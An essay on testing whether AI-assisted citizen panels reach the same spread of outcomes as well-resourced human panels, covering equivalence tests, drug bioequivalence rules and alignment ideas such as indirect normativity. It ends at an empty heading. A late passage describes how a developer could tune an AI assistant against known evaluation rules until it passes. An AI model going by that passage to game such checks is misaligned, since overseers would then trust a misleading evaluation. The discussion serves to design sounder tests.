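# Testing whether AI-assisted deliberation reaches the same range of outcomes as well-resourced human deliberation

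## What is being compared, and why

The claim is that people who deliberate with help from AI reach the same range of conclusions, each about as often, as people who deliberate with ample time, good information and expert advice. Deliberation of the second kind is slow and expensive. If AI help produced the same conclusions more quickly and cheaply, a city could consult its residents far more often, and AI developers who want to base a system's goals on considered human judgement could afford to find out what that judgement is. If it produced different conclusions, cities and developers who used it would be relying on a poor substitute, perhaps without knowing it.

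In an invented example, a city asks panels of twelve residents whether it should charge cars for entering its centre. A panel is one group that deliberates on one question and produces one outcome. Some panels are well-resourced, with several weeks, balanced briefings, experts on call and a trained facilitator. Of these, 50% adopt the charge, 30% adopt it with exemptions, 18% reject it and 2% reach a divergent outcome. A divergent outcome is one outside the range that well-resourced panels regard as acceptable, such as barring residents of the poorer suburbs from the centre altogether. Other panels have less time and fewer staff, and use an AI system to look things up and draft text. Of these, 58% adopt the charge, 30% adopt it with exemptions, 8% reject it and 4% reach a divergent outcome.

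Adoption is the most common outcome in both sets, so comparing only the usual outcome would show no difference. But with AI help, rejection is less than half as common and divergent outcomes are twice as common.

### Forms of deliberation

In deliberation, a group examines a question together and hears reasons and evidence from several sides before reaching a judgement. The best-known public form is the citizens' assembly. Its members, often about a hundred people chosen by lottery, meet over several weekends, question experts and vote on recommendations. Ireland has had one since 2016, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the range of experts who testify. A citizens' jury, which the road-charge panels resemble, is smaller and shorter, with perhaps one or two dozen members who spend a few days on a single question.

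In a deliberative poll, pollsters survey a random sample of citizens, give them briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The result is the change in their individual answers, and the participants never have to agree.

DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 deliberative processes worldwide. A government normally convenes only one assembly on a question, so these processes cover many questions but provide very few repeated answers to any of them, which limits their use for comparing ranges of outcomes.

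Idealized deliberation is deliberation under conditions better than any usually available. Nobody can observe it directly, so in a test, real and well-resourced human panels, called reference panels, have to stand in for it. Theorists disagree about what the ideal requires, and so about which groups should serve as reference panels.

### What the AI does

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. This training enables it to summarise, answer questions, criticise an argument or draft a paragraph. Its simplest use in public consultation is reading what people submit. Officials in Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a disputed land-use question, a volume that Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers previously impossible for a municipal government to handle. Deliberation also requires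 people to answer one another, and an AI system can take at least three roles in the process.

AI can advise one participant at a time. Tessler and colleagues picture an assistant that explains the topic and tests a person's assumptions, or a coach that helps less articulate people express their views. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested a version of the coach on 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Before the group discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an irrelevant video. A language model then scored the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, a coding scheme for how well speakers justify their positions and respect other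 people's. Groups in the chatbot condition scored 0.31 standard deviations above the video groups and 0.27 above the writing groups, a modest gain that was largest where members disagreed. The study mainly measured the quality of discussion, and better discussion may or may not change the verdicts groups reach.

An AI system can also work for the panel as a whole, as mediator or drafter. The most prominent example is the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of common ground from members' written opinions. Such a system influences the outcome through its wording and the options it includes, because members who are short of time may never vote on a compromise that no draft contains. Tessler and colleagues make a similar point about fairness, that counting votes correctly does little for people whose view is missing from every candidate statement.

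Panels with an AI adviser or an AI mediator both count as AI-assisted, since people still do the deliberating. In an AI-agent panel, language models replace the residents. This is by far the cheapest arrangement and the least like human deliberation. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. Its recommendations for later studies include checking whether agents agree on the right answer or merely agree, and checking participation, because nearly every agent joins in while some members of human groups only read along.

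Evidence about AI in one role does not settle how it would perform in the others, because its errors affect the outcome differently in each. Suppose all twelve members of a road-charge panel privately consult a chatbot with a slight lean towards road pricing. The chatbot pushes them all the same way before they meet, and discussion is bad at correcting a mistake that everyone shares. If a system with the same lean is used only for drafting, the members have formed their views without it and can send the draft back. A panel of AI agents has no human members to do this. A finding that AI drafting left verdicts unchanged would therefore be weak evidence about agents, and poor results from agents would be weak evidence against a chatbot adviser.

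### Why the comparison is between distributions

A panel's conclusion depends partly on who happens to be on it. Suppose 60% of the city's residents favour the charge before any discussion, and organisers draw twelve people at random. The binomial formula gives a 66.5% chance that the panel starts with a majority in favour, a 17.7% chance of a six–six split and a 15.8% chance of a majority against, contrary to the city as a whole. Organisers of real assemblies usually balance the lottery by age, sex and district, which reduces this variation but does not eliminate it.

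Balancing groups by opinion also helps, when it is possible. Li and colleagues wanted every group of three to include at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy. Their recruits leaned so heavily one way on federal funding for public broadcasting that the researchers had to relax the rule. No opposing views were present in 52.8% of the groups on that topic, compared with 16.8% of the groups on police use of live facial recognition.

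The order in which people speak probably matters too. The panel may spend its morning on exemptions if a shopkeeper who fears losing customers speaks first, or on air quality if the parent of an asthmatic child does. Some of the variation is also luck, such as an expert giving a bad talk.

We should therefore compare outcome distributions, meaning how often each possible outcome would occur if many comparable panels took up the same question. The percentages in the road-charge example are two such distributions. A single panel is one draw from a distribution and gives very little information about it. If one AI-assisted panel rejects the charge, its outcome matches that of 18% of reference panels. Even a divergent outcome occurs in one reference panel in fifty.

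One could reasonably object that if equally well-informed panels disagree because of who spoke first, their disagreement seems like a defect, and it is odd to ask AI-assisted panels to reproduce it. Perhaps AI help should make panels more consistent, as it does in the example, where two randomly chosen reference panels reach the same kind of outcome 37% of the time and two AI-assisted panels do so 43% of the time. But better information can make panels more consistent, and so can giving every panel the same nudge, and we can't tell which happened from the percentages alone. The missing rejections might be mistakes that good briefing corrected, or a defensible minority position that the AI system talked people out of. Comparing distributions reveals a difference that needs explaining, which comparing typical answers would have missed.

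### Where the claim comes from

In AI alignment, the hope comes from an approach that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as an attempt to specify an AI's values by reference to, for example, what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of writing the values down directly.

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) precisely defines an AI's goal as whatever values an emulated human would finally settle on after thinking for as long as necessary in a hypothetical environment with access to powerful resources. The definition amounts to a program that would output the goal if someone ran it for an extremely long time. The AI acts on its best estimate of that output, so nobody has to carry out the deliberation. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of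 controlling AI, but he thought it was the first exact specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. One worry was whether an AI could reason usefully about such a remote computation.

Any practical version of such a scheme replaces the long deliberation with something shorter, or with a prediction, so its users need a reason to think that the replacement reaches the same outcome. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) explicitly proposes such a replacement for groups. Its ideal is direct negotiation among everyone whom a decision might affect. Since that is hardly ever feasible, it proposes simulating or approximating the negotiation. The methods range from actual negotiation down to stored rules of conduct, which take the least computation and are the least accurate. How much accuracy is lost at each step down is an empirical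 question.

Democratic theorists came to a similar hope because deliberation is hard to scale. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that equality, mass participation and thoughtful deliberation are hard to achieve together. A national vote achieves equality and participation with little deliberation, while a deliberative poll achieves equality and deliberation only for a small sample. Cost and delay add to the problem. Tessler and colleagues recall the reform of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, in which patients, doctors and experts took 20 years to work out a system that won wide praise. They suggest that an AI mediator could serve 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then merge the tables' statements ten at a time. They also think that no human mediator could combine 1,000 opinions directly, so it may be hard to find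 a human-run process for comparison at that scale.

The case for using AI-assisted deliberation in a democracy can hold even if its outcomes sometimes differ from those of well-resourced human deliberation. Participants still learn from the cheaper assembly, and a government can decline its advice. If an AI system takes its goals from a substitute for deliberation, there may be no similar opportunity to reject the result.

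Nobody seems to have stated the distributional claim explicitly. Christiano's definition yields a single output, and much of the democratic writing asks whether AI makes discussion larger, fairer or better informed. But parts of the idea are much older. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and he used "spread" for cases where that extrapolation has several probable results. Where the spread is large, he wanted the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. On that view, an AI-assisted process that eliminated the spread would remove the signal to wait. *SIAI CV critique* objects that a prediction of what humanity would want is really a probability distribution over futures, and that no single collective wish may hold across all of them. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits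 of idealized values*, lists indeterminacy as a problem for any theory that defines what someone should value as what an idealized version of them would value.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* comes closest to making the full claim. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote it in 2021 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and it is mainly about how to get an AI to report what it knows, a problem they call ELK. An appendix describes a revised version of indirect normativity, in which a person chooses whom to trust with the next decision, by default themselves a day later. That delegate chooses another, and so on down a long chain until someone is wise enough to judge the far future. The three concede that it is unclear whether such a chain ends well, but they think the question is basically the same without AI. This is close to claiming that deliberation has the same prospects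 with or without AI, and they offer no test of it. They also do not mean AI to do the deliberating. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* a reply from ARC distinguishes using AI as a tool for moral deliberation from using it as a replacement, and adds that every proposal so far for using it as a replacement had seemed "really bad".

Their treatment of manipulation comes even closer to comparing distributions. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person sincerely concludes that the world should be full of paperclips. They can see nothing wrong with their reasoning. But they might have seen many other advertisements that looked just as harmless, and in nearly all of those cases they would have thought the paperclip plan was a bad one. The sign of manipulation is that the conclusion is rare among deliberations that looked equally good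 at the start.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu give a counterexample to trusting the average conclusion. Suppose an AI considers many possible atmospheres, and in most of them people slowly lose their minds. Sane conclusions would then be rare, and trusting the average would mean accepting insane ones. They therefore set aside the presumption in favour of the average when one situation most resembles the conditions in which humans have historically lived and reasoned. The same caution applies to a city's panels. Rarity can be grounds for suspecting an outcome, but before calling it divergent, someone must decide which conditions of deliberation are good, and then ask people who deliberated under them whether they could accept it.

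## Stating the claim so that a test can refute it

Two people could look at the road-charge percentages and disagree about whether AI help had led to the same range of outcomes, because the claim is not yet specific about which outcomes have to match, on which questions, or how closely. Organisers should settle these details before the first panel meets, because afterwards they could easily choose the version of the claim that the results support.

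### What counts as the outcome

The simplest outcome to compare is the panel's verdict. Verdicts are easy to count, and a city usually acts on them, but the same verdict can cover different policies. Two panels may both adopt the charge with exemptions, even though one exempts disabled drivers and the other exempts every delivery van in the city.

Panels could instead rank the three options on the ballot. This gives six possible results and shows whether a panel that adopts the charge ranks rejection second or last. But spreading the same number of panels over more categories makes the estimate for each one less precise.

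A written recommendation contains the most information, including conditions and reasons, but coders have to sort the texts into categories before anyone can count them. If the coders can tell from the style which panels had an AI drafter, their expectations may influence the sorting.

A fourth possibility is to measure participants' own opinions some months later. This shows whether the conclusion lasted, since members may agree with a fluent draft on the day and later change their minds. But the twelve members of a panel influence one another, so 100 panels provide 100 independent observations, not 1,200.

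Whether to test the verdicts or the text of the recommendations depends on what people will do with the result. A city that intends to carry out the verdicts should test those, but a developer who plans to train an AI system on the recommendations has to test the text, because panels can reach the same verdict for quite different reasons.

### Which questions, and whether errors may cancel

A claim about "public policy" in general is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can dismiss any question on which it fails as untypical. A claim about "transport questions that come before city councils" is easier to refute, because organisers can list those questions and then test all of them or a random sample.

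They also have to decide whether the match must hold for each question or only on average. Suppose panels also consider whether to close a shopping street to cars, and reference panels approve the closure 50% of the time and AI-assisted panels 42%. AI help has lowered approval of the closure by 8 points and raised approval of the road charge by 8 points. These changes cancel out, so average approval across the two questions is 50% with or without AI.

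Averaging the sizes of the errors, regardless of direction, solves this problem, since the average is then 8 points. But the average can still be low when the error on one question is very large. If AI-assisted panels match perfectly on nineteen questions and are 60 points off on the twentieth, the average error is only 3 points.

The strictest version of the claim requires a match on every question, which even a harmless AI system can easily fail to achieve. If such a system has an 80% chance of passing on each of ten questions, and the results are independent, it passes on all ten only 11% of the time. A reasonable compromise is to require a close match on most questions and to set a wider limit on the mismatch allowed on any question.

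### Four claims of increasing strength

The weakest claim is that AI-assisted panels end up with the same average opinion as reference panels. A stronger claim adds that their opinions are equally spread out. An even stronger claim is that each verdict occurs about as often in both groups. To see how one of these claims can be true while another is false, suppose each panel's support for the charge after discussion is a number from 0 to 10, and a panel adopts the charge if its number is above 5.

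| Support across panels | Average | Standard deviation | Panels that adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 4, half at 8 | 6 | 2 | 50% |
| All at 6 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| One eighth at 2, three quarters at 6, one eighth at 10 | 6 | 2 | 87.5% |

All three sets have the same average, and the first and third also have the same spread, yet their adoption rates are far apart.

Language models that stand in for survey respondents can similarly match the average human answer without matching the distribution of answers. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, compared models with the people in a 2010 experiment on buying instant noodles in Korea. The experiment's data were not public, so the models had probably not seen them in training. For the quantity bought, no model, even among those that matched the human averages well, came closer to the human distribution than a baseline that ignored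 the experimental conditions and reproduced the pooled human answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes too little variance as a consistent finding about simulated samples. An AI-assisted panel still has its human members, so it may not lose variety in the same way, but a test that compared only averages would not detect such a loss.

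The fourth claim is that divergent outcomes are no more common in AI-assisted deliberation than in well-resourced human deliberation. This claim would be redundant if an experiment could show that the two distributions of outcomes were identical, but it can only show that they are close. Distributions that are close overall can still have very different rates of a rare outcome. For example, a rule that allowed the rate of each outcome to differ by up to 10 percentage points would let divergent outcomes rise from 2% to almost 12%.

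### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose organisers run 100 panels of each kind, and 50 reference panels and 58 AI-assisted panels adopt the charge. If the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 8 points about a quarter of the time, so an ordinary significance test would find no significant difference. This result does not show that AI help makes no difference, because the same data are also compatible with a true gap of 15 points. Treating a non-significant result as evidence of equality would also favour studies with fewer panels, because they are less likely to find a significant difference.

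This mistake is common. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence after a test for a difference was non-significant. Only 23% used a suitable test with a limit set in advance. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) still count this mistake among the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

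Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they are willing to accept. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large, and conclude that the two rates are equivalent only if the data make this assumption untenable. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. Let p₁ and p₂ be the adoption rates in the AI-assisted and reference panels, and let the margin Δ be 10 percentage points. There are two hypotheses to reject:

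- the true difference is −Δ or lower, so AI-assisted panels adopt the charge much less often
- the true difference is Δ or higher, so they adopt it much more often

With n₁ and n₂ panels and observed difference d = p₁ − p₂, the test statistics are

z₁ = (d + Δ) / SE and z₂ = (d − Δ) / SE

where SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

*Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials* gives this standard error for proportions, and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the corresponding formulas for averages. At the usual 5% level, the researcher rejects the first hypothesis if z₁ is at least 1.645 and the second if z₂ is at most −1.645, and must reject both to claim equivalence. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that running two tests does not require a stricter threshold, because the true difference cannot be both very low and very high, so at most one hypothesis can be true.

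For the 100 panels of each kind, SE is 0.070. The value z₁ = 0.18/0.070 = 2.56 rules out a much lower adoption rate. But z₂ = −0.02/0.070 = −0.28 is well above −1.645, so a much higher adoption rate remains possible and the organisers cannot claim equivalence.

An equivalent method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies within the margin. The table shows the result if the observed rates stay at 50% and 58% while the number of panels grows.

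| Panels of each kind | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.6 to 19.6 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 4.3 to 11.7 | Yes | No |
| 4,000 | 6.2 to 9.8 | Yes | Yes |

The first row is inconclusive. In the last row, AI help has a statistically significant effect on the adoption rate, but the effect is smaller than the largest one the organisers said they would accept. Lakens lists one further possibility, equivalence without a significant difference, which would occur with 1,000 panels of each kind if the observed rates were 50% and 51%.

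Adoption needs a limit in both directions because neither a higher nor a lower rate is better in itself. For divergent outcomes, organisers need only a one-sided non-inferiority test, which shows that the rate has not risen by more than the margin, since nobody would object if AI help made these outcomes rarer. The choice of test can reverse a result. *AltRA-Test* (2026) is a method for deciding whether a language model can label data as well as human annotators. In its simulations, models that were better than the humans passed 98.4% of the time under the original rule and 3.0% of the time under an equivalence rule.

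### Setting the margin

The test depends on the 10-point margin, which can't be derived from the statistics. The best basis for choosing it is how much harm a difference would do. Tomek and colleagues give an example from physiology, in which a drug halves the force of a muscle and researchers want to know whether acid build-up explains it. Earlier work suggests that pH would have to change by about 0.3 units to have this effect, so they could set the margin at 0.1, well below that.

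A government can set the margin for divergent outcomes in the same way, by working backwards from the number it could tolerate. If 500 AI-assisted panels meet each year across a country, one extra percentage point of divergent outcomes means five more recommendations a year that reference panels would find unacceptable. A government that could tolerate no more than five extra should set this margin at one point, even if it allows ten points for adoption.

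Basing the margin on statistical power is more convenient but harder to defend. When no theoretical or practical limit is available, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect. With 100 observations in each group, that is 0.414 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points for an adoption rate near 50%. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), which extends equivalence testing from averages to whole distributions, also derives a margin from the desired power. Such margins may be acceptable in exploratory research, but here they would let organisers with less money tolerate larger errors.

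A standard margin borrowed from other research can be too small to test in practice. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives 0.01 as a typical margin for responses on a scale from 0 to 1. For verdicts, that is one percentage point, and confirming that AI-assisted and human panels agree that closely would take more than 40,000 panels of each kind.

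Organisers who cannot agree on a margin could report results for many margins. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops valid tests for this, with a curve that relates the margin to the error rate. Someone would still have to decide whether the margin the data supported was small enough.

The other principled basis is human variability. If two sets of reference panels differ by some amount, it seems unfair to require AI-assisted panels to match them much more closely than that. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) applies this idea to simulated participants in business experiments, using the average distance between pairs of human datasets as its benchmark. But badly run reference panels vary more, which makes the test easier to pass.

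### How drug regulators do it

Drug regulators have had to balance harm and variability for decades. A company that wants to sell a generic drug usually has to show that the drug delivers about as much active ingredient to the bloodstream as the original does. This is called bioequivalence, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has defined it in several ways.

Average bioequivalence compares only the averages. In FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001), the condition is

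−ln 1.25 ≤ μT − μR ≤ ln 1.25

where μT and μR are the average logarithms of the measured exposure for the test product and the reference product. On the original scale, the ratio of the averages has to lie between 80% and 125%, and the whole 90% confidence interval has to fit inside those limits. The figures rest on a clinical judgement that a product outside them should not reach the market.

Population bioequivalence also takes account of spread. Give the generic to one person and the original to another, and the expected squared difference between their readings is (μT − μR)² + σT² + σR², where σT² and σR² are the variances of the two products. Give both people the original, and it is 2σR². The criterion is a rearranged comparison of these two quantities:

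((μT − μR)² + σT² − σR²) / σR² ≤ θ

Its left side is zero for identical products, and θ is the regulatory limit. If the original varies very little, a fixed constant replaces σR² in the denominator so that the standard does not become impossibly strict.

This is close to what a panel test needs, but it gives a better score to a less variable test product, because that product's variance enters with a plus sign. On the 0–10 scale of support, suppose reference panels have a standard deviation of 2 and AI-assisted panels a standard deviation of 1. Their averages could differ by 1.7 points and the numerator would still be negative, at 2.89 + 1 − 4 = −0.11, which is better than the 0 that two identical processes would get. FDA partly addresses this by also requiring the observed ratio of averages to lie between 80% and 125%, which detects a shifted average but not a loss of variety. Less variation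 is an improvement in tablets, but in panels it may mean that a defensible minority position has been lost, so a panel test also needs a lower limit on spread.

Reference-scaled average bioequivalence makes the margin itself depend on variability. In FDA's draft revision of *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), the criterion for highly variable drugs is

(μT − μR)² / σWR² ≤ (ln 1.25 / 0.25)² ≈ 0.80

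where σWR is the standard deviation when the same person takes the original repeatedly. The averages may therefore differ by up to 0.89 σWR. If σWR is 0.5, the limits widen from 80–125% to 64–156%. FDA allows this only when the estimate of σWR is at least 0.294, and the observed ratio must still lie between 80% and 125%, which stops a noisy original from excusing a large shift. For drugs where a small change in dose can do serious harm, the generic has to pass both the scaled and the ordinary test.

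A study of panels cannot apply the scaled criterion exactly, because a panel cannot forget its first deliberation and start again. The closest equivalent is to use the variation between different panels, as in population bioequivalence. Scaling the margin to human variability and then capping it still carries over well, and divergent outcomes should get the stricter treatment that the FDA gives to dangerous drugs.

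FDA has also had to be selective. According to its 2022 draft, regulators mainly used population bioequivalence for certain laboratory tests and did not then use a third version based on differences within individuals. The final version, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), replaced the 2001 guidance in May and expanded the material on population and reference-scaled methods.

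When a study compares two products by their effect on patients, the FDA generally recommends a third group that receives a placebo. If neither product beats the placebo, their similar results don't show that they are equally effective. Organisers could likewise include some panels that get only half an hour and no briefing. If these panels' verdicts also match those of the reference panels, the question is too easy or the measure too crude to show that AI help is harmless.

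With these pieces, a city could commit in advance to a claim such as that, on each listed question, adoption and rejection rates differ by less than 10 points in either direction and the rate of divergent outcomes rises by less than one point. The invented AI-assisted panels would fail this test. Their adoption rate is within the margin, but their rejection rate is 10 points lower and their rate of divergent outcomes is 2 points higher.

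### Indistinguishability as an alternative

These tests need a list of outcomes to count, which is awkward for written recommendations. Computer scientists also define two sources as equivalent if no test from a stated class can distinguish them. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, developed this definition for programs that predict probabilities, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years. In their example, a medical board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random using the program's predicted probabilities. The program passes if the board cannot tell which it has received.

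Carried over to panels, the definition needs a class of distinguishers, which are rules that take a question q and an outcome o and return 1 or 0. AI-assisted panels pass if every rule A in the class satisfies

|Pr[A(q, o) = 1 for reference panels] − Pr[A(q, o) = 1 for AI-assisted panels]| ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance. One rule might return 1 whenever a panel adopts the charge, which gives a gap of 8 points in the road-charge example. The best rule for a single verdict returns 1 for adoption or a divergent outcome, and its gap is 62% − 52% = 10 points. Someone who used it to guess the source of a verdict, with both sources equally likely, would be right 55% of the time.

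The definition covers rankings and full texts as well as verdicts, because a rule can be applied to any of them. Dwork and colleagues worked with yes-or-no outcomes, and *Defensive Generation* (2026) extends the method to outcomes with many categories. A rule can also be limited to one question, which reveals errors that cancel out when results are averaged across questions. For example, suppose a rule returns 1 only when the question is the road charge and the verdict is adoption. If half the panels consider that question, the gap is 4 points. With twenty equally common questions, it shrinks to 0.4 points, so organisers have to divide the gap by the question's share of panels or set a very small ε.

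Some differences can be detected only by a rule that uses several outcomes at once. Suppose all AI-assisted panels in a given month use the same version of a model, and they all adopt the charge in half the months and all reject it in the other half. If reference panels split evenly and independently, no rule can distinguish the two sources using a single verdict. A rule that compares two verdicts from the same month would soon distinguish them, because the AI-assisted panels always agree with each other.

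But indistinguishability does not measure harm. Dwork and colleagues point out that a distinguisher's output of 1 does not mean "good" or "bad". A harmless system could fail because a rule detects a drafter's tendency to write long sentences. If divergent outcomes doubled from 2% to 4%, the gap would be only 2 points, and the system would pass with ε set at 5 points. Organisers would have to remove stylistic clues and set a separate, smaller tolerance for the outcomes they fear.

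Passing is also less informative when the class of rules is narrow. Dwork and colleagues show that a predictor can pass every efficient test in a class and still be far from the truth. They build such a predictor by finding a rule that distinguishes its outcomes from real ones, correcting the predictor against that rule, and repeating until no rule in the class succeeds. A developer who knew the organisers' rules could tune an AI assistant in much the same way, so the organisers should keep some rules secret until the developer has finished changing the system.

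## Choosing the human groups that represent the ideal

If a city gives its reference panels only one evening and a leaflet, AI-assisted panels that reach the same outcomes have only matched people who were rushed and mostly guessing. Organisers therefore have to decide what good deliberation requires and which affordable panels come close enough to it.

### Accounts of the ideal

Fishkin's account is the closest to practice. Democracy Journal's *Can we deliberate please* quotes his 1991 definition of a deliberative poll as one that "models what the public would think" if the public had a better chance to assess the questions. Fishkin (2018) calls the random sample a microcosm of society, so its considered opinions represent everyone's. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* presents the changes in opinion as the conclusions the public would reach if people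 were better informed and more engaged. Nobody can check this claim directly, because the whole public never deliberates, but organisers can check whether several random samples reach similar conclusions.

In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) define deliberation as weighing competing considerations through discussion that meets five conditions. Speakers support their arguments with reasonably accurate facts, and others answer with counterarguments. Participants talk and listen with civility, judge arguments on their merits regardless of who makes them, and consider every view that a significant part of the population holds. These conditions are purely procedural, so a panel can meet all five and reach any verdict. Fishkin and Luskin also hold that a discussion can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, which suits a test that compares better and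 worse panels.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas sets stricter conditions. Everyone able to contribute may take part, question any claim and express any need, and only the strength of the arguments should change anyone's mind. A norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept its consequences in such a discussion. On a strict reading, a panel that adopts the road charge by seven votes to five has not finished deliberating. Some of the variation among reference panels would then arise only because the panels ran out of time.

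A person can work towards John Rawls's ideal, reflective equilibrium, without a group. They compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and revise either until the two fit together. For example, someone may believe that drivers should pay for the pollution they cause, but also that a nurse should not have to pay to drive to a night shift. They have to give up one belief or find a principle that explains the exception. A panel can imitate this process by discussing hard cases and writing down its principles, but its verdict alone would not show whether the members' judgements and principles fit together.

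AI alignment researchers have made at least eight proposals for finding out what people would value after long reflection:

| Proposal | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Long reflection | A person or group thinks for a very long time under good conditions |
| Uploads | Computer emulations of human brains do the same thinking faster |
| Counterfactual oracles | An AI predicts what people would say after, for example, a week of thought, and they continue from there |
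| Imitation-based amplification | A person splits a question into parts for AI assistants, and new assistants learn to imitate the person and the old assistants working together |
| Reward-based amplification | The work is divided in the same way, but the assistants learn from rewards instead of by imitation |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue over what a person should conclude, and the person follows one line of argument instead of all of them |
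| Coherent extrapolated volition | An AI works out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster |
| Ambitious value learning | An AI infers human values from a great deal of data |

Of the eight approaches, only long reflection relies on ordinary people to do the thinking, so only it could be tried on a small scale by a city. The other seven hand some or all of the thinking to a computer, so they could be tested but can't serve as an independent human standard. Even long reflection is vague about who takes part, how long they have and how they vote.

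In an online exchange, alignment researchers also discussed defining ideal reasoning by the outcomes that a group of people would reach in an ideally safe and supportive environment. A practical process would pass if its distribution of outcomes was acceptably similar to the group's. The researcher who described this approach doubted that many processes would pass, or that anyone could gather convincing evidence in time. The alternative is to define good reasoning directly and check processes against the definition, but nobody has a definition precise enough to use.

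### Turning an ideal into a panel

Organisers who choose members at random give every resident the same chance of taking part. Fishkin and Luskin add that random samples match the population on average, and that organisers can calculate how far a single sample is likely to differ from it. People can still decline, and in the polls Fishkin and Luskin reviewed, those who attended were slightly older, better educated and more interested in the topic than those who did not.

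A panel of transport economists would know more about congestion than a panel of residents, but its members would have similar training and would probably adopt the congestion charge more often. Habermas's account favours a panel of the people the decision affects, including commuters who live outside the city. Suppose 60% of residents and 30% of commuters initially support the charge. A panel of six residents and six commuters would start with 45% support on average, compared with 60% for a panel of residents alone.

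More time lets members learn more and reconsider. In a typical deliberative poll, people have several weeks at home with the briefing, followed by a weekend of meetings. Fishkin and Luskin consider the time at home less valuable, because people mostly talk to others like themselves and use sources they already agree with. An extra day of meetings may therefore achieve more than an extra month at home. But longer meetings lose members who work shifts or have young children, so the verdicts may change simply because different people are in the room.

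Briefing material can have a large effect on participants' opinions. At a 1999 Australian poll on becoming a republic, the share of participants who knew how the prime minister could remove a president under the proposal rose from 16% to 73%, and support for the proposal rose by 16%. Across several polls, Fishkin and Luskin report that the participants who knew most at the end accounted for a disproportionate share of the net change in opinion. If a road-charge briefing covers air quality thoroughly and barely mentions bus fares, the best-informed members may all move the same way. If it leaves out exemptions, the verdict that 30% of reference panels reach may disappear. Organisers usually ask an advisory board of stakeholders to check the briefing, so the choice of board matters too.

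Members mostly ask experts about costs, consequences and trade-offs, and experts disagree about these. Fishkin and Luskin therefore want a balanced set of perspectives, but balance can mean equal numbers from each side or numbers in proportion to expert opinion. Suppose nine in ten transport researchers think the charge would reduce traffic. If organisers invited equal numbers, the question would look evenly disputed, and this would probably lead to more rejections of the charge. Inviting researchers in proportion would leave one sceptic to answer nine colleagues.

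Trained moderators encourage shy members, restrain talkative ones and make sure that every major argument is heard. One reason to use them is that, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, groups tend to become more extreme in whichever direction their majority already leans. Fishkin and Luskin found no such general tendency in deliberative polls, where about half of the small groups became more extreme and about half did not. But a moderator can also steer a discussion, and even insisting on calm may affect the result. Members may learn something from an angry parent's account of a child's asthma attack that they would not learn from a polite summary. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith asks why ideal reflection should happen in "a cool hour, instead of a hot one", and he doubts that the facts alone can answer this.

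The decision rule can affect a panel's outcome more than discussion does. Suppose again that 60% of residents favour the charge, and that discussion changes nobody's mind. A random panel of twelve has a 66.5% chance of adopting the charge by simple majority, but a 43.8% chance if adoption takes eight votes and a 0.2% chance if it takes all twelve. A unanimity rule gives members a strong reason to keep talking, but it also favours compromise. Rethink Priorities' *Deliberation may improve decision-making* distinguishes a negotiated agreement from a genuine consensus, in which people's preferences change. Panels that have to be unanimous may grant more exemptions even if nobody has changed their mind.

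*Deliberation verses outcome* points out that a committee also needs an acceptable way to combine its members' judgements into a coherent group judgement. This is difficult because majority votes can contradict each other. Suppose every member thinks the city should adopt the charge if and only if it would cut traffic and the city could compensate poorer drivers. Four members believe both statements, four believe only that traffic would fall, and four believe only that compensation is possible. If the committee votes on each statement separately, both pass eight to four, which implies adoption, but if it votes on the charge itself, the charge loses eight to four.

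### Whether different idealizations agree

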